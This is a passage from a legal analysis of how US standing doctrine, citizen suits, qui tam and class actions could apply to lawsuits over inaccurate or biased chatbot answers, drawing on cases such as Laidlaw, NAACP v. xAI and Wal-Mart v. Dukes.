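The avoidance has to be reasonable. Ginsburg contrasted *Laidlaw* with *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which a man was denied an order against police chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. The residents in *Laidlaw* knew that the discharges were continuing, and the permit set a limit on mercury.

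Laidlaw also argued that a penalty paid to the Treasury did nothing for the residents. Ginsburg replied that penalties provide redress by deterring further violations that would affect them. This argument applies only if the violations are continuing when the plaintiff sues. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Court had held that citizens could not seek penalties for violations that were wholly in the past. If a defendant stops after the suit is filed, the case normally continues unless it is "absolutely clear" that the violations will not happen again. Laidlaw had since closed the plant but kept its permit, so the Court left the lower courts to decide whether that standard was met.

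Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He wrote that counting vague concern as an injury, after a finding that the river was unharmed, turned the injury requirement into "a sham". He also objected that a resident who has stopped swimming can demand penalties far out of proportion to her loss, and that a national group, which he called a "self-appointed mini-EPA", can use the threat of those penalties to make a company fund its favourite projects. Kennedy joined the majority but noted that nobody had properly argued whether the Constitution lets private people pursue public fines. A challenge of that kind is now in court in *NAACP v. xAI*.

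Scalia's description of the remedy is accurate, but citizen suits are useful against a diffuse harm largely because the remedy is out of proportion to each plaintiff's injury. Each resident had lost some afternoons by a river, which would not have justified a federal case on its own.

### Groups that sue for themselves

Friends of the Earth sued on behalf of its members. A group can do this if at least one member could have sued alone, the case fits the group's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. A group can also sue over an injury to itself, but the Supreme Court has made such suits much harder to bring.

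In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations that oppose abortion challenged decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to relax the rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They said the decisions had forced them to divert resources from other work to commission studies, petition the agency and educate the public. Many groups had made this kind of argument, citing *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Otherwise, he argued, every group in the country could challenge any policy it disliked by spending a dollar to oppose it.

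Kavanaugh read *Havens* narrowly but did not overrule it. The plaintiff in that case, HOME, helped people on low incomes find housing. A property company gave HOME's black employees false information about vacant apartments, which damaged HOME's counselling service. Kavanaugh compared HOME to a shop that sues a manufacturer for selling it defective goods. He called the case unusual and said the Court had been careful not to extend it. The doctors who sued alongside the associations lost too. They had said that they might have to treat more patients with complications, and Kavanaugh replied that a doctor who expects more car accidents cannot challenge a higher speed limit on that ground. The Volokh Conspiracy treated the decision as a retreat both from standing based on diverted resources and from standing for people offended by someone else's conduct.

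Lower courts are now arguing over how much of *Havens* still applies. On 24 April 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in a challenge to a Texas law that makes illegal entry into the state a crime. The plaintiffs were a county and two nonprofits that give legal help to immigrants. 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing* (2026), a post on a blog about the court, reports that the majority found no standing, because the law applied to immigrants and the nonprofits had chosen to spend money in response to it. The dissenting judges thought the nonprofits resembled HOME, because the law would make it harder for them to provide their counselling service.

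*Havens* is a good precedent for some victims of AI errors because the injury came from false information. Suppose a debt advice charity pays for a chatbot that its staff use to look up filing deadlines, and the chatbot gives them wrong dates. Like HOME, the charity received the false information directly, and the errors interfered with its main work. A charity that does not use the chatbot but spends time correcting clients who do is closer to the doctors who expected more patients, and after the Fifth Circuit's ruling it would probably lose in Texas. The encyclopedia that pays staff to remove AI-generated falsehoods is in between. Checking facts is its ordinary business, not a campaign against AI, but the falsehoods usually reach it through other people's websites. HOME also had a statute that prohibited the lie. The debt charity would need a law that prohibited giving it the wrong dates,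 or at least a contract with the chatbot's maker.

### The White House East Wing

On 31 August 2026 the Supreme Court again considered when a loss of enjoyment counts as an injury. The government had demolished the East Wing of the White House and was replacing it with a ballroom above an underground military installation. The National Trust for Historic Preservation argued that Congress had never authorised the ballroom, and a district judge ordered most above-ground construction to stop. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the Court suspended that order by five votes to four.

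The Trust had relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, a professor of history and historic preservation who lives in Washington. She expected to visit the neighbourhood about once a month, and said the scale, height and massing of the ballroom would injure her aesthetic, cultural and historical interests. The majority, in an unsigned opinion, thought this was "mere offense, disagreement, or distaste", which has never been enough for standing. The majority reasoned that nearly every government project offends somebody, so accepting her claim would let almost anyone sue over anything. Her expertise made no difference, because standing does not depend on how much a person cares about a subject. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had made a similar point in *Bost*.

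The Trust pointed to the environmental cases. The majority replied that the residents in *Laidlaw* had given up fishing, swimming and other activities, and so had lost more than a pleasant view. It also said that wanting to see an animal, such as the crocodile in *Lujan*, is an interest the law recognises, but that a plaintiff must also show a concrete injury to that interest.

Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. He argued that Hoagland had more than a dislike of the ballroom, because she regularly went to look at a particular building and the government was changing what she would see. The Court had held in 2009 that harm to a plaintiff's "mere esthetic interests" can be enough for standing. Roberts acknowledged that people swim in rivers as well as look at them, but wrote that looking at a historic building is the main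 way to enjoy it. He complained that under the majority's view, a wish to look at a crocodile can support a lawsuit but a wish to look at the White House cannot.

Roberts has the stronger argument on precedent. The majority does not fully explain why a ruined view injures someone in a forest but merely offends them in a city. One possible answer is that a building's design is a matter of taste in a way that an animal's extinction is not, but the majority does not develop this in its order.

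The two sides also disagree about how the order affects the earlier cases. The majority said that it left them intact, and it found only that the government was "likely" to win on standing, since this was an emergency order and not a final ruling. Dorf reads the order as narrowing the environmental precedents, so that even someone with a deep personal interest in a place now has no injury if she loses only the chance to observe it. Someone who stops swimming in a polluted river still has exactly the injury that the majority described with approval, so the title of Dorf's post goes too far in saying that standing in environmental cases has become "impossible". The order puts at risk the standing of people who mainly watch, such as birdwatchers. The Court accepted whale watchers as plaintiffs in 1986, and a lower court now has to decide whether that still holds.

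The order would plainly defeat a reader who sues because she finds AI-generated text ugly, misleading or bad for public life. To rely on *Laidlaw*, she has to say what she has had to give up doing.

### A permit for wrong answers

Suppose Congress passed a version of the Clean Water Act for chatbots. Any company with more than ten million users would need a permit, which would allow no more than 2% of its chatbot's answers about fees and deadlines to be wrong. The company would measure its error rate every month and publish the result. A user could sue after 60 days' notice unless the government was already suing, and penalties would go to the Treasury.

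The notice period, the bar on duplicate suits, the penalties and the lawyers' fees would carry over almost unchanged. The penalties would be especially helpful because nobody could say which of the 100 million users in the chatbot example lost money, and a judge could fine the company without knowing. The limit, the monitoring and the connection between plaintiff and pollution are much harder to copy.

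Chemists agree on how to measure mercury, which is the same substance in every sample, but chatbots' wrong answers vary. In the European Broadcasting Union's study, journalists found significant issues more than twice as often as major accuracy problems, so a company's compliance could depend on which definition Congress chose. Questions about fees and deadlines are a good place to start because they usually have one right answer. A limit on misleading summaries of political news would be close to unworkable and would face First Amendment objections much sooner. Congress could base the numerical limit on what the best comparable chatbots achieve, much as it bases many water permits on what available treatment technology can do. That would also establish what the company should have done, which Mark Walters could not show.

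The monitoring data do not exist yet. Laidlaw could meter its discharge, but someone has to check a chatbot's answers to find out which are wrong. The company would have to draw a random sample of real questions, remove personal details and pay people or use another system to grade the answers. The sample would also have to be large. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, a test of 10,000 answers would nearly always give a result between 1.7% and 2.3%, so a result of 3% would be strong evidence of a violation. A test of 100 answers could easily give anything from 0% to 5%. NPR's comparison of chatbots and search engines was useful journalism, but it used 30 questions, too few to support a penalty. Congress should make failure to test a violation in itself, as it is under the Clean Water Act. Such violations are usually easier to prove than the pollution they conceal, and Laidlaw broke its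 monitoring and reporting rules hundreds of times.

Location also narrows who can sue over a polluted river. People who live beside it and swim in it have an obvious connection to what the factory discharges, and people in another state do not. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is regular use, which at least excludes someone who has never opened it. But swimmers in a river share the same water, while each chatbot user gets different answers, so a company could fairly say that its chatbot's error rate on tax deadlines has no effect on a person who asks only for recipes. Limits on error rates would therefore have to be specific to a subject, and the plaintiff would have to show that she asks about it.

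This scheme would not cover AI text that has already spread across the web. The Clean Water Act has a similar weakness, because its permits cover identifiable sources such as pipes and leave out most farmland runoff. A reader who complains that AI text has degraded the web as a whole is making the ecosystem argument that Scalia rejected in *Lujan*, and a scientist who says that it has contaminated her field is roughly in the elephant keeper's position. Kennedy declined to rule out such theories in every case, but the Court has not yet accepted one.

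### Avoiding a river and avoiding a chatbot

Under this law, a user might argue for standing the way the residents of Roebuck did. She used to ask the chatbot about benefit deadlines every week, but after reading that it was over its limit, she stopped relying on it for them and now spends an hour on the phone instead. She does not have to find a wrong answer or show that one cost her money, the two requirements that the user in the original example could not meet.

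She resembles the residents in *Laidlaw* in the ways that mattered to Ginsburg. The violations are continuing, the company's own report shows them, and her reaction is reasonable. The permit is essential because, without a legal limit and a published figure, a company would compare her to the *Murthy* plaintiffs who censored themselves.

The company would answer that a chatbot is easier to replace than a river, since the plaintiff can switch to a competitor in a minute, perhaps for free. That makes her injury small, but an injury only has to be an identifiable trifle, and an hour on the phone is at least that. The company's argument is stronger if she ignored a more accurate free chatbot, because the lost hour then looks like her own choice.

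*Thele v. Google* raises a more difficult objection, because the court there counted it against the Gmail users that they could turn Gemini off. The residents of Roebuck could also protect themselves by staying out of the river, and the Supreme Court treated having to stay out as the injury. The two rulings are consistent if the question is whether the plaintiff gave up something she valued. The Gmail users had never wanted Gemini, so they would lose nothing by switching it off. Someone who found a chatbot useful and had to stop using it for deadlines has lost something. She should also say that she would go back to it if the company met the limit, since otherwise an order would not help her.

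Under this theory, oddly, a cautious user who stops relying on the chatbot has standing, while a trusting user who keeps believing its wrong answers may not. Dorf makes a similar complaint about environmental law, where someone with firm plans to visit polar bears can sue to protect them but someone who would rather leave them undisturbed cannot. This matters less in a citizen suit than in a claim for compensation, because one cautious user is enough to bring the case and an order to meet the limit would protect the trusting users as well.

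AI companies often replace their models within months, so a company that received a notice could release a new model within the 60 days and argue that the violation was wholly past. If the new model met the limit, the notice would have ended the violation without a lawsuit; otherwise, the user could sue over the new model. But the company might also meet the limit for a month, violate it again, and fix the problem each time a notice arrived. Congress could discourage this by letting the government, which does not face the *Steel Co.* rule, collect penalties for past months.

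Kennedy's concurrence in *Lujan* is a guide to drafting a law that lets people sue over unreliable AI answers. Congress should state that such answers force people to give up a useful source of information or spend time checking it, and should give the right to sue to regular users who have done either, not to "any person." Under *TransUnion*, judges would still decide for themselves whether that harm is concrete. The law would be most likely to pass that test if the harm it described matched what the residents in *Laidlaw* had lost.

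A state could also pass its own version and let users enforce it in state court. Flynn and Barsa count 17 states with general provisions that let individuals sue over violations of state environmental law. Article III does not apply to those suits unless the state is running a federal programme. State judges sometimes borrow the federal test anyway, as Michigan's Supreme Court did in a 2007 case against Nestlé. Flynn and Barsa found that people had used the state provisions less than one might expect, and that legislatures and agencies were responsible for many of the obstacles. Massachusetts, for example, lets residents sue only in groups of at least ten.

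## Suing on the public's behalf: NAACP v. xAI and qui tam

In *NAACP v. xAI*, the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company over air pollution from gas turbines that power one of its data centres. The case is relevant to informational harms because the federal government has asked the court to end it. If the government can do that, it could also end a citizen suit over an unreliable chatbot whenever the president objected.

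### Gas turbines in Southaven

According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre that runs xAI's chatbot, Grok. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and must install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP alleged that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year and that xAI had no permit. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that temporary turbines did not need one.

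The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. It asked for an order stopping the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, and for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost xAI about $45 million, nearly all of it payable to the US Treasury.

The complaint follows *Laidlaw* closely. It describes a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, worries about lung disease and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo less than they would like and have relatives over less often. Like the residents of Roebuck in *Laidlaw*, they have given up some of what they enjoyed because of pollution.

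### The government's attempt to end the case

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, says the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. The department said the suit conflicted with federal policy on energy and AI. It attached a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, who wrote that Grok had helped American forces fire on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. But the department told the court that judges had no role in reviewing these reasons.

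*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) makes its statutory argument in three steps. First, the Act lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". Second, someone who intervenes by right has the same status as an original party. Third, a plaintiff may drop a case without the judge's permission if the defendant has not yet filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment, and xAI had filed neither. The third step is the weakest, because a plaintiff who drops out ordinarily gives up only its own claims.

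The Justice Department relied on *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) to argue that the government could also end the NAACP's claims. In that case, the Supreme Court described citizen suits as a supplement to government enforcement. The Court gave the example of officials who agree not to fine a polluter if it installs expensive equipment that it would not otherwise have to install. If citizens could then sue for the same fines, the Court said, the officials would have much less discretion. But the department did not describe any such bargain with xAI.

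The department's constitutional argument starts from Article II, which gives the president the executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. It argued that the executive power includes both seeking fines for the Treasury and deciding to leave a violation unpunished. It accepted that people can sue to recover their own losses, as workers do over discrimination. But Clean Air Act plaintiffs collect no compensation. The department cited Justice Kavanaugh's similar reasoning in *TransUnion*.

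The department argued that the court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading the Act to include a right of dismissal. It did not ask the court to strike down citizen suits. E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* quotes xAI's broader argument that the citizen-suit provision itself violates Article II.

### Judge Brown's rulings

Chief Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi said in August that she intended to reject the government's request. On 18 September, before she had issued a written ruling, the government treated her delay as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case while the appeal was pending.

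On 19 October Brown let the government join the case but not end it. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by the NAACP's lawyers, quotes her conclusion that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act would let the government end the case. According to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), she found that Congress had wanted citizens to be able to sue when regulators declined to act. Congress had also given regulators one way to block such a suit, which was to diligently prosecute their own case, and the EPA had not brought one.

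In 1990 Congress considered but rejected letting the head of the EPA take over a citizen's claim for penalties and end it. Brown gave this only modest weight, as a sign that some members of Congress thought the Act did not already allow it. She considered the national security argument irrelevant to the government's motion.

On 23 October the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", and to make the NAACP pay its costs. Brown had rejected the same argument four days earlier, so the government may mainly have wanted a formal judgment it could appeal.

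A week later, on 30 October, Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the plaintiffs had statutory standing (the Act gives them a right to sue) and that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan. She also held that citizen suits do not violate Article II. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026), which draws on press reports of the opinion, quotes her reasoning that citizens who sue in their own names over harm to themselves are "not exercising the federal government's executive power". Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

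As of late November, the latest development listed on Earthjustice's page about the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, was the 30 October ruling. The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have decided whether the government can end the suit.

The Fifth Circuit could be a difficult court for the NAACP. In 2024 its judges divided over another Clean Air Act citizen suit, against ExxonMobil. Seven judges thought the suit raised no Article II problem, while eight joined an opinion warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role in prosecuting violations. The seven gave three reasons, one of which was that the government supported the suit. The Justice Department has pointed out that this reason does not apply to the xAI case.

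### Enforcement discretion and five decades of practice

The Supreme Court has never decided whether citizen suits for public fines violate Article II, an issue Justice Kennedy called "difficult and fundamental" in *Laidlaw*. Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus said environmental lawyers had been waiting 26 years for somebody to raise it. By August 2026, four such challenges were in federal court, according to the Associated Press report *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* (Phillis, 2026).

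In one of the four, the environmental group Tennessee Riverkeeper is suing the town of Springfield, Tennessee, over sewage. It was the group's 31st suit under the Clean Water Act since 2010. Sean Radomski, a lawyer for the town, argues that the government should have the power to enforce the law because it is accountable to the people. His concern is reasonable, since nobody elected Tennessee Riverkeeper and a small town must spend money defending itself even if it wins. But the group cannot make the rules it enforces, and a judge still has to find a violation before imposing a fine.

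Voters can also hold the government accountable more easily when they can see what it has decided. The decision not to pursue xAI became prominent partly because the NAACP had sued. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's director of enforcement, warned that a president with a veto over these suits could waive the law for friends. Under the Justice Department's theory, a court could not check for this because it could not examine the reasons for a dismissal.

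The NAACP's side relies heavily on Congress's choice in 1970 and on what has happened since. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* (2026), an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in fines and settlements. This record is good evidence that presidents can do their job while citizens also enforce the law, but it is weaker evidence on the constitutional question because the Supreme Court has not had to answer it.

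The current Court may care more about founding-era practice. The Justice Department says there is no record from that period of private people seeking fines payable only to the government. Early Congresses did let private people sue for fines, but the plaintiffs usually kept a share. If the Court treats that difference as decisive, people who sue for a reward would have a stronger historical claim to standing than people who sue for nothing, which would be a strange result for a rule meant to protect the public interest.

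Brown's answer is persuasive as long as *Laidlaw* remains good law. If fines protect the nurse by deterring pollution that would affect her, she is suing for herself, even though the Treasury receives the money. The injury requirement, which usually obstructs suits over diffuse harm, helps the plaintiffs here because it distinguishes them from public prosecutors. A statute that let "any person", injured or not, seek fines from an AI company would fail the standing test and lose this defence. The Justice Department has reserved the right to argue on appeal that *Laidlaw* was wrong about fines.

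A citizen-suit law for chatbots would be safer from this objection if it authorised only court orders and lawyers' fees, though it would also be a weaker deterrent. Most of the department's constitutional argument depends on fines, and Radomski says he is not trying to stop every private suit under federal law.

If the law kept the fines, the outcome of *NAACP v. xAI* could affect it. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Phillis that he would once have given the challenges almost no chance, but that success was now "not implausible". If the government wins, an AI company facing a citizen suit could ask officials to dismiss the case. Many agencies use chatbots, so officials would often have some reason to agree.

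### Qui tam and Vermont Agency v. Stevens

Private people can also enforce public law through qui tam, in which someone sues for the government's own loss and keeps a share of the recovery. The main American example is the False Claims Act of 1863, which covers fraud against the federal government. The person who sues, called the relator, is often an employee who has seen the fraud from inside. The relator files the complaint in secret so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take over the case. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator normally receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over and 25 to 30% if it does not.

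Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency, accused the agency of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects. Any money lost was the federal government's, but the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) that Stevens had standing.

Justice Scalia, writing four months after his dissent in *Laidlaw*, based Stevens's standing on assignment, the legal transfer of a claim from one person to another. A company that buys an unpaid debt can sue the debtor, although the debtor never borrowed from it. Scalia reasoned that the False Claims Act similarly transfers part of the government's claim for damages to the relator, who can then rely on the government's injury. He did not treat the reward itself as an injury, because Stevens could receive it only by suing and winning. Someone who bets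 on a lawsuit also has money at stake in the result, but the bet does not give them standing.

He found support in history, since English courts had heard qui tam suits for centuries and the First Congress had authorised several kinds. Stevens still lost, because the Court held that the Act does not let private people sue a state or its agencies. The Court expressly left open whether qui tam violates Article II.

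### Zafirov and the challenge to qui tam

Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused her employer and other companies of exaggerating patients' illnesses to increase payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The Justice Department left her to pursue the case herself. Judge Kathryn Mizelle dismissed the case in 2024, holding that a relator has enough federal power to count as an officer of the United States, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

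On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, vacated that decision (Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026)). It held that qui tam does not violate the Appointments Clause but declined to rule on the other constitutional objections. The lawyers quoted in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expect a petition to the Supreme Court.

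In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), Justice Thomas suggested in a dissent that qui tam may be unconstitutional. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Barrett, wrote that the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case.

Qui tam is easier to defend in that argument than citizen suits because it has a much longer history and because the False Claims Act expressly lets the government take over or dismiss a case. The Justice Department acknowledged both advantages in its filing against the NAACP, and the Fifth Circuit relied on both when it upheld qui tam in 2001.

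### An injury the government can assign

A whistleblower can already use the False Claims Act against an AI company that lies to a government customer. In a hypothetical case, a company sells a chatbot to a benefits agency for $20 million and certifies that 98% of its answers about deadlines are right, though it knows from its own tests that only 90% are. If the product was worth $12 million, the agency lost $8 million, and the company could owe $24 million plus penalties. An engineer who exposed the lie and won without the Justice Department's help would receive between $6 million and $7.2 million.

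The engineer has the test results, so she does not need to find a user who believed a wrong answer. The reward gives her a reason to risk her job, and her lawyer can work for a share of the reward. But the money recovered would compensate the agency, not the people who missed their deadlines. The company would have committed the same fraud even if nobody had used the chatbot. A company that made no false statement to the government would owe nothing under the Act, however badly it misinformed the public.

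To reach that company, Congress would need to identify a loss that the government itself had suffered. The simplest is expense, such as the time tax officials may spend correcting returns that people filled in wrongly after asking a chatbot. This claim has an advantage over an individual user's because a statistical average can be enough when one party bears all the losses. If a good study showed that a chatbot's errors had cost the tax authority $5 million, the government would not need to identify which returns had caused the expense. The study would still have to separate the chatbot's errors from taxpayers' ordinary mistakes and from the errors of competing chatbots. The claim would also leave out most of the harm, since people who believe something false about history or medicine rarely create work for a tax official.

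Congress could instead forbid carelessly false answers, set a fine and let private people sue on the government's behalf for a share of it. In *Stevens*, Scalia wrote that the government also suffers an injury to its sovereignty when someone breaks its laws. A fine equal to the users' total loss in the chatbot example would be $50 million, and a relator with a quarter share would receive $12.5 million, even if she had never used the chatbot.

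Patent law has a precedent for this. A federal statute once let anyone sue a company that marked its products with false patent numbers to deceive the public, and keep half the fine. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a patent lawyer sued a clothing company whose bow ties carried the numbers of patents that had expired in the 1950s. A federal appeals court held that he had standing because the violation of federal law was itself a sufficient injury to the government, and the statute had assigned him part of the government's claim. The case is unusually close to a suit over misinformation, since the company made the false statements to shoppers and the government had lost no money.

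The Supreme Court has not said whether it agrees. The claim in *Stevens* included the government's lost money, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress can assign a claim based only on a violation of the law. Congress abolished this reward in 2011, after lawyers had filed hundreds of suits over old patent numbers. A reward for finding chatbot errors could produce many more suits, because a lawyer could type in questions until she got a wrong answer, without having to visit a shop. Congress could reduce the problem by basing fines on a properly measured error rate instead of individual mistakes.

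Extending the law from fees and deadlines to public knowledge in general would be harder. The government does not own what people know, so it has no property to protect. If the government claimed an injury whenever a chatbot misinformed people about politics, officials and relators would be seeking fines for false political speech, and the First Amendment would probably block most of those suits.

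Congress would also have to decide how much control to give the executive. Letting officials dismiss suits, as they can under the False Claims Act, would make the law easier to defend under Article II. But the Supreme Court held in *Polansky* that when the government asks to dismiss a suit, judges should nearly always agree, even if the government joined the case late and the relator objects. If the NAACP had sued xAI under a statute like that, it would probably have lost in June.

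## Class actions over a chatbot's biased advice

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with similar claims. They sue for their own losses and those of the people they represent, whereas a qui tam relator sues for the government's loss. If 10,000 people have each lost $100 and a case would cost $500,000, none of them will sue alone, but their claims together are worth $1 million. A lawyer may take the case for a share of the recovery, and the other members don't have to do anything, because a suit for damages includes them unless they opt out. The plaintiffs relied on consumer protection statutes in 25 of the 37 class-action opinions that Yu and Hutson found.

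Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in a 2026 article that class actions will matter even more for AI than for other products, partly because AI cases can be expensive to litigate. A $100,000 claim is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate, but not if it costs $200,000. Examining an algorithm can require expert witnesses, records from outside vendors and a long dispute over trade secrets, and a class has to pay for these only once.

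### What the members must have in common

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for class actions in federal court. A judge must first certify the class after a "rigorous analysis", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions*. The members must share at least one question of law or fact. If they want damages, the common questions must also predominate over the individual ones, meaning the judge could settle most of what matters for everybody at once.

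The Supreme Court made it harder to show a common question in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. It held that a common question must have a common answer that helps resolve every member's claim. Wal-Mart had left most of these decisions to local managers, so the reason one manager passed over one woman did little to explain the decisions about other women.

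Wilf-Townsend points out that the women's case would have been easier if a single algorithm had made the decisions, because experts could have tested it for bias. He calls this the homogenising effect of AI. Tenants and landlords are already arguing over this effect in lawsuits about RealPage, whose software suggests rents for millions of American flats. The tenants say landlords used the software to fix prices. The landlords answer that it only recommended rents, which each of them was free to reject.

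AI can also make customers' experiences differ. Everyone who reads a wrong deadline on a bank's web page sees the same mistake, but customers who ask a chatbot each have a different conversation and may get different answers to the same question. New York City's chatbot once told a reporter from The Markup, a news site, that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. When ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, it told all of them the opposite. Wilf-Townsend cautions against exaggerating this variation, since human advisers' answers vary too.

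Two 2026 rulings summarized in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) suggest that the differentiating effect could be a serious problem for chatbot users. In *Turner v. Liberty Mutual*, a former employee alleged that company representatives had misled staff about their medical benefits after a merger. The judge refused to certify a class because liability depended on what representatives had told each person by phone or email, and on whether that person had relied on it. A company could make the same argument about millions of chatbot conversations.

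In *Clippinger v. State Farm*, a driver said that the insurer undervalued wrecked cars by deducting a "typical negotiation adjustment" from each car's value. She proposed rerunning State Farm's formula without the deduction. The Sixth Circuit refused to certify the class because State Farm was entitled to argue about what each car was worth. So even a uniform algorithm may not be enough to certify a class if its effect on each person depends on that person's circumstances.

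According to Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Spring 2026* (2026), the Fourth Circuit now lets judges deny class certification based on the complaint alone if it shows that common questions do not predominate. A company could then defeat a class before handing over the conversation logs that might have shown how similar the chatbot's answers were.

A class must also be defined so that people can tell who is in it. "Everyone to whom the chatbot gave a filing date later than the true one" is an objective definition, while "everyone whom the chatbot misled" is a poor one because it depends on what each person believed. Applying the objective definition might require searching millions of logs, but the Tenth Circuit held in *Rider v. OXY* (2026) that a large search is no obstacle if the criteria are clear. Some other courts also want proof that the search is practical.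 An oil company has asked the Supreme Court to consider a related question, as Mealey's reported in *Oil-Well Interest Class Gets More Time To Respond To Ascertainability Petition* (2026).

### Five thousand customers and one thousand victims

Wilf-Townsend uses a hypothetical case called Self-Dealing Chatbot to show what a class might do that no individual could. A brokerage firm that is legally required to act in its customers' best interests has a chatbot that recommends products especially profitable for the firm to 5,000 customers. Surveys and expert witnesses establish that an unbiased chatbot would have recommended them to only 4,000. The firm has therefore steered 1,000 customers towards the wrong product, but nobody knows who they are.

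He calls this a probabilistic wrong, visible in the group but not in any one member. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that her version of events is more likely true than not, and each of these customers has only a one in five chance of being a victim. If they sued one at a time, all 5,000 could lose, although the firm certainly harmed 1,000 of them.

Replaying a customer's conversation once with an unbiased chatbot might not show whether bias changed her recommendation. The chatbot's replies depend on everything she typed before and are partly random by design, so the recommendation could change from one run to the next. Experts could also build several unbiased chatbots that disagreed about what to recommend to her. Replaying the conversation hundreds of times might still help some customers. If the firm's chatbot recommended the product to a customer in 90% of runs and an unbiased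 one did so in 10%, the chance that bias explains her recommendation would be about 89%. The firm would presumably contest every replay, as State Farm contested the value of every car.

Wilf-Townsend proposes proportionate damages. A court would calculate the total loss of the 1,000 victims and divide it equally among all 5,000 people, so each would receive 20% of a full award. He gives no dollar figures, but if each victim lost $1,000, the possible outcomes would be as follows.

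| Rule | Firm pays in total | Each of the 1,000 victims receives | Each of the other 4,000 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability without individual proof | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportionate damages | $1 million | $200 | $200 |
| Full liability to everyone | $5 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Proportionate damages compensate people badly, because the victims are still $800 short and 80% of the money goes to customers who lost nothing. They work much better as a deterrent, because the firm pays exactly for the harm it caused. A firm that made an extra $800 from each victim would gain $800,000 from steering if it owed no damages, but would lose $200,000 under proportionate damages. Full liability would also deter steering, but a firm that expected to pay five times the harm for any measurable bias might withdraw a chatbot that served most people well.

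The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the firm's experts persuaded the court that an unbiased chatbot would have made 4,500 of the recommendations, there would be only 500 victims and the damages would fall by half. The two sides would at least argue about the baseline only once, using data about all the customers.

In 1984 the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed proportionate liability for toxic chemicals, which may cause a known share of a town's cancers without anyone being able to tell which ones. Under the usual rule, a company responsible for 20% of the cancers may pay nothing, while one responsible for 60% may pay for all of them, since every patient can say that the chemical was probably the cause. Judges have been reluctant to adopt Rosenberg's proposal on their own, but Wilf-Townsend thinks new AI statutes are an opportunity to try it.

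### Judges and averages

In *Dukes*, Justice Antonin Scalia rejected a plan to try a sample of the women's claims and apply the average result to the rest. He called it "Trial by Formula" and said it would deprive Wal-Mart of its defences to individual claims. Under federal law, a rule of procedure may not enlarge anyone's substantive rights, so joining a class cannot give a person a claim she would not have had alone.

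The Court was more accepting of averages in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant wanted overtime pay for the minutes they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded the time, so their expert filmed several hundred workers and calculated averages. The Court allowed this because any worker suing alone could have used the same study to estimate his own hours.

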